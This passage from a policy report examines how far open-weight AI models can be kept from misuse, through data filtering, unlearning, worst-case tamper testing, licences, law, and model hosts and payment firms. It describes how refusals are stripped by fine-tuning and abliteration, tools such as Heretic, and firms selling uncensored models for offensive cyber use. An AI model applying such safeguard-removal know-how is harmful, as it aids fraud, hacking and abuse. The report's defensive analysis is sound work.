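The main practical difficulty is deciding what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one filter that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it removed was a target. A document about vaccines may have one passage that a developer wants to remove and fifty pages that it wants to keep.

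*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as the test subject and models of many sizes. Filtering by token reduced medical ability as much as filtering by document did, with less harm to other abilities. It also worked better as the models grew. The largest models showed a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that a filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation.

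The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned. An attacker wouldn't necessarily have to spend 7,000 times as much to teach it. Still, the trend is encouraging, because O'Brien and colleagues' models were far smaller than anything near the frontier. Rathi and Radford also found that they could still train a filtered model to respond properly to questions about medicine. So a developer can combine filtering with refusals, even though the model knows little about the subject it refuses to discuss.

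OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering their pretraining data. When O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, no frontier developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it knew the filter had worked.

### Taking the knowledge out again

Unlearning means trying to erase a subject from a model that has already learned it. It would be much more convenient than filtering, since a developer could apply it to a finished model without paying for another pretraining run. But *Beyond Data Filtering* describes the existing methods as brittle. The knowledge often returns after further training, even on an unrelated subject, and sometimes a rephrased question brings it out. Most unlearning therefore seems to hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

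In 2025, Lee and co-authors found a possible way round this by adding distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating an old one's output. They first suppress the unwanted ability in the old model. The old model's weights may still hold traces of the ability, but its output no longer shows it, so the new model has nothing to copy. O'Brien and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Lee and co-authors tested it only on models of up to 500 million weights, with attacks of no more than 500 steps. Distillation is also less convenient than unlearning alone, because the developer has to train a second model.

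A third idea is to let the model learn the dangerous material but control which weights store it. During training, text labeled as dangerous mainly changes a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes before publishing the model. A company could, in principle, keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted biologists.

The main advantage over filtering is an effect called absorption. Once the set-aside weights have begun to specialise in a subject, the model tends to store related text there too, even if nobody labelled it. The labels can therefore be incomplete, which helps a lot because they are so imprecise. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts, so it can't fix an existing model.

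### Which harms each defence can reach

Filtering works best when a harm depends on a narrow body of knowledge that appears in recognisable documents and that few ordinary users need. Parts of virology fit fairly well. A model trained without material on making viruses more infectious can still write software, summarise contracts and explain how vaccines work. Some legitimate researchers would lose a useful tool, but they are a small group, and a provider could give them access to a hosted model after checking who they are.

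Filtering training data is much less suited to removing hacking skill, because so much of that skill is ordinary programming. A model that can follow how a program uses memory, notice a mistake and fix it already has much of the skill needed to exploit that mistake. A developer could filter out malware samples and hacking manuals, but also removing everything that teaches a model how software goes wrong would make it a very poor programmer.

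GLM-5.3 is an imperfect example of the problem. eWeek took its results as a sign that general coding models can develop offensive abilities as their training improves. But Axios reports that Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so not all of its skill came from general coding. A more cautious developer could leave that practice out. Filtering the pretraining data wouldn't have the same effect, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its new skill after pretraining.

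A developer might still be able to hold back the most dangerous skill, which is turning software flaws into working attacks. In Z.ai's own tests, which Baptista and Chen report, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%). The two skills can evidently develop at different speeds, and someone who wants to repair software mostly needs the first. Moonshot seems to have reasoned this way when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. But if it did so by suppressing a skill the model had already learned, the record of refusals and unlearning suggests that fine-tuning could restore it.

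Filtering training data does even less to prevent fraud and harassment, since writing a phishing email takes no special knowledge. Developers can train a model to refuse when the purpose is obvious, but these refusals are as easy to remove as any others.

For sexual images of children, the filter would have to apply to an image generator's training pictures. Removing abuse images is the first step, but a generator may still be able to combine what it learned from lawful sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. A developer that wants to rule this out may have to exclude all sexual images. Some adults would lose a lawful use, but this would hardly affect anyone who wants the generator for work.

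### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least find out in advance what it would produce. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated such tampering by fine-tuning the larger of the two models with its own training methods to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. According to the model card, even this version stayed below the "High" level of capability, at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model was already about as good.

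This is the kind of evaluation that Casper and co-authors called for in their list of open problems, but government testers haven't always done it. CAISI left GLM-5.2's own safeguards in place, and says its results on refusals show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompting. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the abilities of the open models it tested in July, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

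OpenAI's approach has weaknesses too. A developer can test only with current methods and tools, but the weights stay in circulation for years while people find better ways to fine-tune them. Comparing each new model with the open models already available can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If every release is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, each developer can truthfully report that it has added little, even though the total increase after ten releases may be large.

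The developer also has to be willing to change its decision based on the test. Gpt-oss passed, so we can't infer from its release what OpenAI would have done with a model that failed. During GLM-5.3's two-week delay, Z.ai either never tried to remove its own safeguards, or found they were easy to remove and published the model anyway.

### What the added cost is worth

Nothing described here can stop a group with enough money, skill and data, because if all else failed, the group could train the missing ability into a model as the original developer would have done. Unless the developer encrypts the weights so that only certain chips can run them, a restriction survives only in the sense that removing it takes more money and effort than most people will spend.

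To restore filtered knowledge, an attacker has to pay for chip time, collect the right texts and recognise which ones are reliable. A trained virologist could judge the texts but probably doesn't need the model's help, while a novice who does need it would have much more trouble.

Whether a restriction survives also depends on how many people want it gone, because one person can remove it and share the modified model with everybody else. Many people want a model without refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction, testing security systems, or avoiding lectures, so somebody will nearly always make one. Very few people want a model with its knowledge of dangerous viruses restored, and fewer still would post one publicly. Even if restoring that knowledge were as easy as removing refusals, it would probably happen less often.

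A filter is worth little, however, if another developer publishes an equally capable model without one. Filtering would have to become normal among all developers near the open-weight frontier, including Chinese ones. That is a lot to hope for, but developers would give up less by filtering than by not publishing their models, since filtering is cheap and seems to leave a model's other capabilities intact.

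## Whether licences and the law bind a person at home

A developer that can't build a rule into the weights can still put it in the licence, which sets the terms on which others may use the model. Behavioural-use clauses forbid specific uses, such as writing malware or impersonating someone. Meta and Google made such clauses familiar, but in 2026 both published new open-weight models without them.

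### What the licences forbid

People who use Llama, Meta's older family of open-weight models, must accept an acceptable-use policy. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes the Llama 2 version, which forbids promoting terrorism, impersonating people without permission and practising law or medicine without a licence. But Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights for local use, under Apache 2.0 in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Like the MIT licence, this standard software licence allows any use, as long as people who pass the work on keep the licence text and credits. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, called it "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", as Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*.

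Google made the same change. Its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, incorporate a list of prohibited uses, but *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the new generation under Apache 2.0. The list still applies on Google's own servers, so a request can break Google's rules there without breaking them at home. When Dawid_M asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a reply explained that the Prohibited Use Policy applied because the requests went through Google's service, and that it did not apply to downloaded weights.

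OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also under Apache 2.0, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co, and the only condition in their short usage policy is that users obey the law.

Some leading Chinese developers have added restrictions to their model licences. Many of them had adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025, after DeepSeek chose MIT for R1, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. The new restrictions mostly apply to large businesses. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign an agreement with Moonshot if their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026). Blanco found that GLM-5.3's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, but that companies that host models for others and earn more than $10 billion a year must first pass a security review by Z.ai.

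| Model | Licence | Forbids named uses? | Conditions for large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Yes | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No | None |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Yes | None based on size |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | No, but users must obey the law | None |
| DeepSeek V4, recent Qwen text models | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Not in the licence | None |
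| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own, close to MIT | No | Security review for the largest hosts |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Apparently not | Agreement for hosts above $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Yes | Agreement above a revenue threshold |

Behavioural-use clauses are therefore becoming rarer in new releases from the best-known developers, though MiniMax M3 is an exception. They are still common on older models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, of about 605,000 models with a stated licence, 19% had one written specially for AI, the category that includes most of these clauses.

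Competition probably explains much of the change. In April 2025 Willison argued that Llama's licence was becoming a liability for Meta because people could now choose from several other good open models.

### What a developer could sue for

Suppose Meta discovered that someone had used Llama at home to write phishing emails. Meta's most useful claim would be under copyright, which binds everyone who copies a work, whether or not they agreed to any terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, an American appeals court, held that copyright holders can use copyright to enforce the licence terms of software they give away.

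Robert Jacobsen managed a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let anyone copy and change the files if they kept the authors' names and said what they had changed. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files in a commercial product and did neither. The trial court thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. The appeal court held that permission to copy depended on meeting the terms, so anyone who copied the files without meeting them infringed copyright. This matters for free software because its author has no lost sales to claim under a contract but may still want a court to stop the copying.

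Lawyers call a term like Jacobsen's a condition, because it limits the permission itself. A covenant is a promise that comes with the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court treated a ban on bots in the game World of Warcraft as a covenant, because using one didn't infringe any of Blizzard's rights under copyright. A ban on phishing looks more like the ban on bots than like a duty to keep the credits. Meta could therefore lose a copyright case even if it owned the copyright in Llama's weights.

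A developer may not own a copyright in its model's weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fall outside American copyright, which requires a human author. People choose a model's training data and methods, but an algorithm sets the billions of individual weights. The Copyright Office already refuses to register pictures that a model produced from a prompt alone, and a developer has no closer control over each weight than a person writing a prompt has over the picture. Weights are also mostly functional, and copyright excludes methods of operation.

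Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people can't read it any more than they can read a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code comes from text that programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But it usually doesn't own that data, and it would have to argue that the model contains copies of it, which is what authors suing AI companies allege. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but users can switch to another program.

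These are predictions about what judges would decide, and a judge might see more human choice in training than Henderson and Lemley do. But they cite scholars who have reached similar conclusions about Canadian and European law.

Without copyright, Meta would have to sue for breach of contract. People must click to accept the terms on its official download page, which is normally enough to form a contract in the United States. But federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright, and courts disagree about the test for deciding which ones. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to survive more often than bans on building competing models, because harmful-use bans concern deception or danger more than copying.

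Meta would also have to show what it had lost. The phishing victims lost money, but they aren't parties to the contract, and any harm to Meta's reputation would be hard to price. If a host broke Kimi K3's revenue clause, Moonshot could point to the fee it would have charged. This difference may help explain why developers are adding clauses about revenue while dropping those about behaviour.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where misuse was obvious. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of the first Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. AI companies also have reason to avoid such cases because they train on material from websites whose terms often forbid it, and a ruling that made terms easier to enforce could hurt them.

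Two other American laws offer developers little help. The Copyright Office takes the view that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that film studios used against DeCSS. The main computer-crime statute covers people who break into systems or parts of systems that are closed to them, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It probably doesn't cover someone who removes the filter from a model already on their own disk.

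### Copies that arrive without their terms

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A hobbyist who accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result under the MIT licence may have breached the contract with Meta. Someone who then downloads the new version has not agreed to Meta's terms, so if copyright does not protect the weights, Meta probably has no claim against that person.

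*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models on Hugging Face. The licence differed in about 15% of the pairs, mostly changing from a strict licence to a looser one. When the Gemma licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms required anyone who passed on a modified model to include them. Still, about 85% of the derived models kept their parent's licence label, so the average uploader isn't trying to shed restrictions.

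The losses look much larger when models are built into software. Jewitt and colleagues traced popular models into more than 136,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and judged that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Of the links from models with an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% led to a project that also had one.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the terms disappear. A program that has the user's computer download Llama from Hugging Face doesn't pass on a copy itself, and the user may still see Meta's terms when downloading it. The count also depends on the method. Checking the links against a European Commission compatibility table turned up conflicts in only 3.2% of them, though the table doesn't cover the special terms of AI licences.

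People often neglect even the licence conditions that are easy to meet. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or a similar licence and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications that used models with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. If so few people copy a standard notice, it is unlikely that more would follow a long list of forbidden uses.

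Several people have often modified a model before someone runs it at home. As tianpan.co points out, the file a person loads into Ollama may be a quantised copy of a model that someone else fine-tuned from another. The user may have no idea whose rules applied to the earlier versions.

### Laws that apply without a licence

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. Much of what usage policies prohibit is already a crime. Someone who breaks into a server commits the same offence if they wrote the exploit by hand or got it from a local model, and phishing is fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email.

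A person can break the law before attacking or defrauding anyone. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess a program or data for use in fraud, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to obtain a tool intending to hack with it. Both could apply to a model on a home computer, but they depend on what the owner intends to do with it, so a security tester could lawfully keep the same model.

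Countries differ on whether making a sexual deepfake in private is a crime. The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish one without the consent of the person shown, with up to two years in prison if that person is an adult. It doesn't forbid making one and keeping it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to, and the offence took effect in early 2026.

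Since the mid-1990s, the law in England and Wales has also forbidden making realistic computer-generated abuse images of children, even for private use. American law gives somewhat more protection to what people keep at home. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make obscene images of children, with possessing them, and with sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. The other charges stood, and the government appealed the dismissal.

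Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A person could commit it by keeping a model fine-tuned for that purpose on a disk, without generating a picture. An ordinary image generator wouldn't count, because nobody made or adapted it to produce such images. British offences often take effect some time after Parliament passes them, on a date ministers choose, so the bill's text doesn't show that prosecutors can use this one yet.

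Unlike licences, these laws apply to someone who never saw the developer's terms, and the threat of prison deters people with no money to pay damages. But the police still have to learn of the offence. They learned of the Wisconsin man because Instagram reported his account. Someone who shows the images to nobody may never prompt such a report, so a ban on private creation depends mostly on people choosing to obey it, or on the police searching a computer for another reason.

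### What companies have to lose

Companies are easier to find than people at home, and a company that runs an open-weight model takes on duties that a hosted provider would otherwise share. The law firm Cooley warns that such a company may have no provider to cover its legal costs if the output infringes copyright or harms someone. The company also has to secure the system and monitor its use. Cooley advises companies to check the licence first and to trace the history of any model that someone else has modified.

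A customer may do the tracing instead. tianpan.co describes a supplier that builds a product on a fine-tuned model. A year later, a large customer's lawyers trace the model back through several versions and find that the original licence forbids its use in the customer's industry. The supplier then has to rebuild the product or lose the sale. The blog presents this as typical without documenting a case, but it shows how a clause could bind a company even if no court would enforce it, because the customer can refuse to buy. An insurer or an auditor could make the same check before offering cover or approving accounts.

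Public authorities can also sue companies without relying on the developer's licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produced fake nude pictures of real people. The complaint, which Henderson and Lemley cite, describes how people had modified open-source models to make such pictures. The city sued under California's law against unfair business practices and asked for penalties and a court order. Such a law regulates business activity, so it would not apply to a person who does the same thing at home for private use.

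In Europe, companies are about to face stricter liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The new rules will apply to products that reach the market after that date. Suppose a company sells a medical assistant built on an open-weight model, and a defect in it leads a patient to take the wrong dose. The patient would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A judge could order the company to disclose evidence, and the company couldn't use its terms of service to escape liability.

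The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model would normally be exempt, while a company that built the model into a product would be liable for its defects. It is less clear how courts will treat a developer like Z.ai, which gives its weights away but also sells access to the same models. Models whose licences set special conditions for large hosts, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, might also fall outside the exemption.

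This gives companies a strong reason to test what they sell but offers little to most victims of deliberate misuse. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses their savings to a phishing email would have to pursue the sender, and a model that wrote a convincing email on request probably wasn't defective anyway.

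## Whether hosts, software makers and payment firms can hold a line

A licence does little to restrain someone using a model at home, but that person still relies on others for the model and the software to run it. The files usually come from a hosting site, often after a stranger has converted them to a smaller format. The companies and volunteers who host the files, convert them or make the software could refuse to handle models whose safeguards someone has removed, and payment firms could press them to do so.

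### From Z.ai's upload to a home machine

Z.ai put GLM-5.3's weights on Hugging Face on 25 August 2026, and other people soon began converting them for smaller machines. By 2 September, according to Blanco, the site also hosted Unsloth's quantised copies, three independent versions in a compact Nvidia format, and several other conversions, including one for Apple computers. One programmer's conversion of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had 27,387 downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes people who quantise and adapt models as a new layer of intermediaries.

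The converted file needs a runtime, a program that loads the weights and produces text. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. Ollama and LM Studio, which are easier for beginners, rely on it. The download page for Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* gives one command that installs llama.cpp and another that downloads a heavily compressed copy of the model and starts it.

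Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied 7,681 changes to llama.cpp from its first three years. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 104 families of models, but the companies behind those models had made only 6.7% of the changes that dealt with models. Llama.cpp's core team and people with no known employer had made nearly two thirds.

In February 2026 llama.cpp's core team became employees of Hugging Face, whose staff had already written the script that converts models into llama.cpp's format and the feature that loads them straight from Hugging Face's site. So one company now stores the model files, employs the runtime's main developers and maintains the connection between them. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to everyone's models and hardware. Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a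 $500 million investment from Nvidia because it didn't want a single dominant investor.

Few parties are on this path, and some have more control over it than others. Llama.cpp's developers could delay a whole new family of models by not supporting its design. Blocking altered copies would be much harder, because a GLM-5.3 without refusals has the same design as the original and differs only in some of its numbers. The program is also open-source, so anyone could publish a version without the block. The hosting site has a better chance, because if it deletes a model's page, the one-line command stops working for everyone.

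People who don't want to type commands can get AI tools from app stores. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, but this doesn't catch everything. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make fake nudes.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any sexual content involving minors. A model that never refuses requests isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes.

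Many such models are "abliterated", which means that somebody has found and suppressed the internal activity that leads the model to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", after a popular tool for removing refusals. In early October it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another GLM-5.3 copy by the same uploader, who claims that this one refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users have to accept some conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not others, but the most obvious difference between these two is that the removed one was advertised for offensive cyber use.

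*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered, uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each. Only 16.5% carried the site's "Not-For-All-Audiences" mark, which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

Lee and colleagues describe Hugging Face as a point that nearly everyone has to pass through, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies a few accounts there that matter most. The security firm searched for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models. At least 1,055 accounts had made the modified models, and most of them had published just one, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest, mradermacher, takes public requests and converts models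 with a partly automated system.

10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements, so these totals are approximate. It also counted pages on the site, which doesn't measure how many people use the models or what for. It then looked at 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses.

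Hugging Face has much more control over its Spaces, which are browser-based demonstrations that run on its own infrastructure. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had an AI model examine the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for forbidden content, and none checked the user's request. The researchers also asked nine highly ranked image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

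Hugging Face has reportedly replied that it can't technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain why it can't. A single filter for every Space might well be difficult, since other people write the code for each one, but the company could require the most popular image editors to include a filter. If it doesn't check what runs on its own infrastructure, it is unlikely to examine three million downloadable models closely.

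### How payment firms changed Civitai

Payment firms constrained Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, more than its own rules did. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), counted 34,439 models on the site tagged "celebrity". People downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing generator to draw a particular person. Making one took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

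The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women. They didn't generate any images, so they couldn't measure how many of the models people used for pornography. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models had the tag "nude", but 14.5% had "sexy", and some uploaders probably hid their models' purpose to stay within the rules. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but didn't ban models that could make them. Hugging Face had stricter rules that required consent for any depiction, but it still hosted almost 200 of the models.

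Civitai earned money from memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz. In May 2025 it lost its card processor, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported, and had to stop taking card payments from 23 May. The day before, it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, also under pressure from payment firms.

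Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised on Discord to save as many models as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face by July 2025, about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai. The rest may be on other sites, and millions of earlier downloads are still on people's disks, but the ban broke up the largest known collection. Hugging Face later removed some material of this kind. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that some or all of the content from uploaders Transformer had previously identified was gone, though most still had accounts.

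Payment firms could force Civitai to act within days because it sold things to individuals by card. They have less influence over Hugging Face, which earns most of its money from businesses, and none over a volunteer who gives files away.

Hosts, software makers and payment firms could put more pressure on companies that sell altered models. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its safeguards on 31 August 2026, six days after Z.ai published the weights. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company advertises the model for "offensive cyber" and other work that most models refuse, although the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Another company, Venice.ai, sells access to several uncensored models and paid a well-known hobbyist to make one of them.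 Volunteers then published 73 converted copies of that model, so it would remain available even if Venice closed. Some of Venice's customers might then run a copy at home, where no company could see what they were doing.

### Why one removed copy could matter

Suppose a million people would misuse a model if it didn't refuse, and 1% of them know how to remove the refusals. Then 10,000 people can misuse it. If one of them posts an altered copy where 30% of the million will find it, the number rises to about 300,000. Deleting that copy won't stop the 10,000, but it may stop many of the others.

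Deletion rarely makes a model impossible to find, so the useful comparison is between how many people find it before and after. Let s be the share who can alter the model themselves and f the share of everyone else who find a copy. The number who can misuse it is then

1,000,000 × (s + (1 − s) × f)

| Share who can alter the model | Nobody finds a copy | 5% find one | 30% find one |
|---|---|---|---|
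| 1% | 10,000 | 59,500 | 307,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 145,000 | 370,000 |

These figures are invented to show which quantities matter. In the first row, a removal that cuts f from 30% to 5% prevents four fifths of the misuse, even though copies are still available. In the second row, it prevents about three fifths because fewer people need the copy.

Some evidence suggests that misusers divide roughly this way. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that technically skilled makers of fake sexual images tend to exchange tools and advice on some forums, such as 4chan, and less skilled ones on others, such as Reddit.

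The share of people who can alter a model themselves is probably growing, though. Until late 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals. The free tool Heretic made it possible with a single command. In the months after its release, people published about 338 new uncensored models a month, up from 89, according to 10a Labs. If the tools become easy enough, most people who want an altered model will be able to make one, and deleting copies will achieve very little.

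The calculation also treats every misuser as equally dangerous. That is misleading for a biological attack, because the 10,000 people whom removal doesn't stop could include the one who would carry it out.

### Mirrors, torrents and hosts abroad

10a Labs is pessimistic about removing originals, because each has an average of 2.4 compressed copies on other pages. But the copies are unevenly spread. The producer huihui-ai accounts for 192 originals and about 1,800 copies, so the other originals average fewer than two copies each, and some may have none. The firm also says that models from Triangle104, the second-busiest copying account, are still available elsewhere although the account is gone from Hugging Face. It doesn't say how many of that account's 936 copies have duplicates, or how easy the duplicates are to find.

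Its data on software suggest that convenience matters more than the number of copies. The number of new GitHub programs using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic increased the supply of these models, around the time Ollama's model library matured. About 30% of the programs use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that Ollama's library offers by default. The timing could be a coincidence. Even so, Ollama could remove Dolphin from its library at any time, and people would then have to find and import the file themselves.

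The leak of Meta's first LLaMA weights is the best-known case of a developer losing control over distribution. Meta began sharing the weights with approved researchers in late February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted them on 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files from each other without a central host. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies spread faster than it could get them removed.

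The leak put the files within anyone's reach, but running them still took effort. Meta's code was written for an expensive Nvidia graphics card. Then llama.cpp, released the same month, let people run a quantised copy on an ordinary computer. A torrent also suits people who already know what they are looking for, while people can come across a model on a popular hosting site just by browsing. So the leak is strong evidence that skilled and curious people will get a file they want, but weaker evidence that everyone else will.

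The size of large models helps hosts somewhat, because the files are hard for anyone else to distribute. If all of the roughly 75,000 early downloads of Unsloth's GLM-5.3 had been complete 4-bit copies, Hugging Face would have sent out about 28 million gigabytes. Many were surely smaller or incomplete, but few volunteers could pay for even a small part of that. Torrent users can share the load, as long as enough of them keep the 377 GB file available. A LoRA for a celebrity's face is much easier to pass on because the file is small. People can also use LoRAs to remove a language model's refusals, by downloading the official weights and adding a small file from somewhere else.

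If Hugging Face deleted every altered model, a host in another country could replace it as the source. China has its own large model library, ModelScope, which 10a Labs didn't search and which could host the models unless Chinese regulators objected. Hugging Face has an advantage because the download commands in popular programs now point to it, but it could lose that advantage if it became much stricter than its rivals. If somebody updated those commands, ordinary users might not notice the change.

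Hosts also can't find every copy automatically. Sites can catch known abuse images by comparing files against a list, but quantising a model changes the whole file, so an exact match would fail. For now, moderators can rely on labels, because most uploaders say what their model is and where it came from. If labels led to deletion, uploaders would stop using them. But an uploader who hides a model's purpose from moderators also hides it from most people searching for it, which lowers f even if the file stays up.

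### What removal costs other people

The three busiest copying accounts made about 40% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Triangle104 is already gone, and Hugging Face could delete the other two. One belongs to RichardErkhov, a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, only a small part of them uncensored. Deleting that account would also remove thousands of ordinary conversions that people with modest computers rely on. Other volunteers would probably replace those in time, but they could replace the uncensored ones too.

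Many people also have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for running models at home. Members wanted privacy, reliability and a chance to experiment, and some wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship. Researchers need altered models to study how refusals work and fail. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about having such models on Hugging Face.

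Security teams are the usual example of people whom removal would hurt. After hosted models failed Hugging Face during its July 2026 breach, Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, urged other companies to set up an open model before they need one. The GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used was not an abliterated copy, so the case is a good argument against removing capable open models but has little bearing on removing altered copies. Testers who simulate attacks have a stronger reason to want altered copies, since an unaltered model may refuse a task that looks malicious.

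Hosts with broad discretion may also apply it unevenly. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, the company took down models that imitated the voice of China's leader but left up similar ones of the American president. Payment firms are even less accountable to uploaders, who aren't their customers and have nowhere to appeal. Civitai's users lost harmless pictures of public figures along with the pornography.

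A rule against models advertised for attacks, or for sexual images of real people, would avoid most of these drawbacks. Hugging Face seems to have applied a similar rule to the GLM-5.3 copy in October. An uploader can evade such a rule by giving the model a duller name, but some people who would have misused it will then never come across it.

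## Whether hardware can carry the rules

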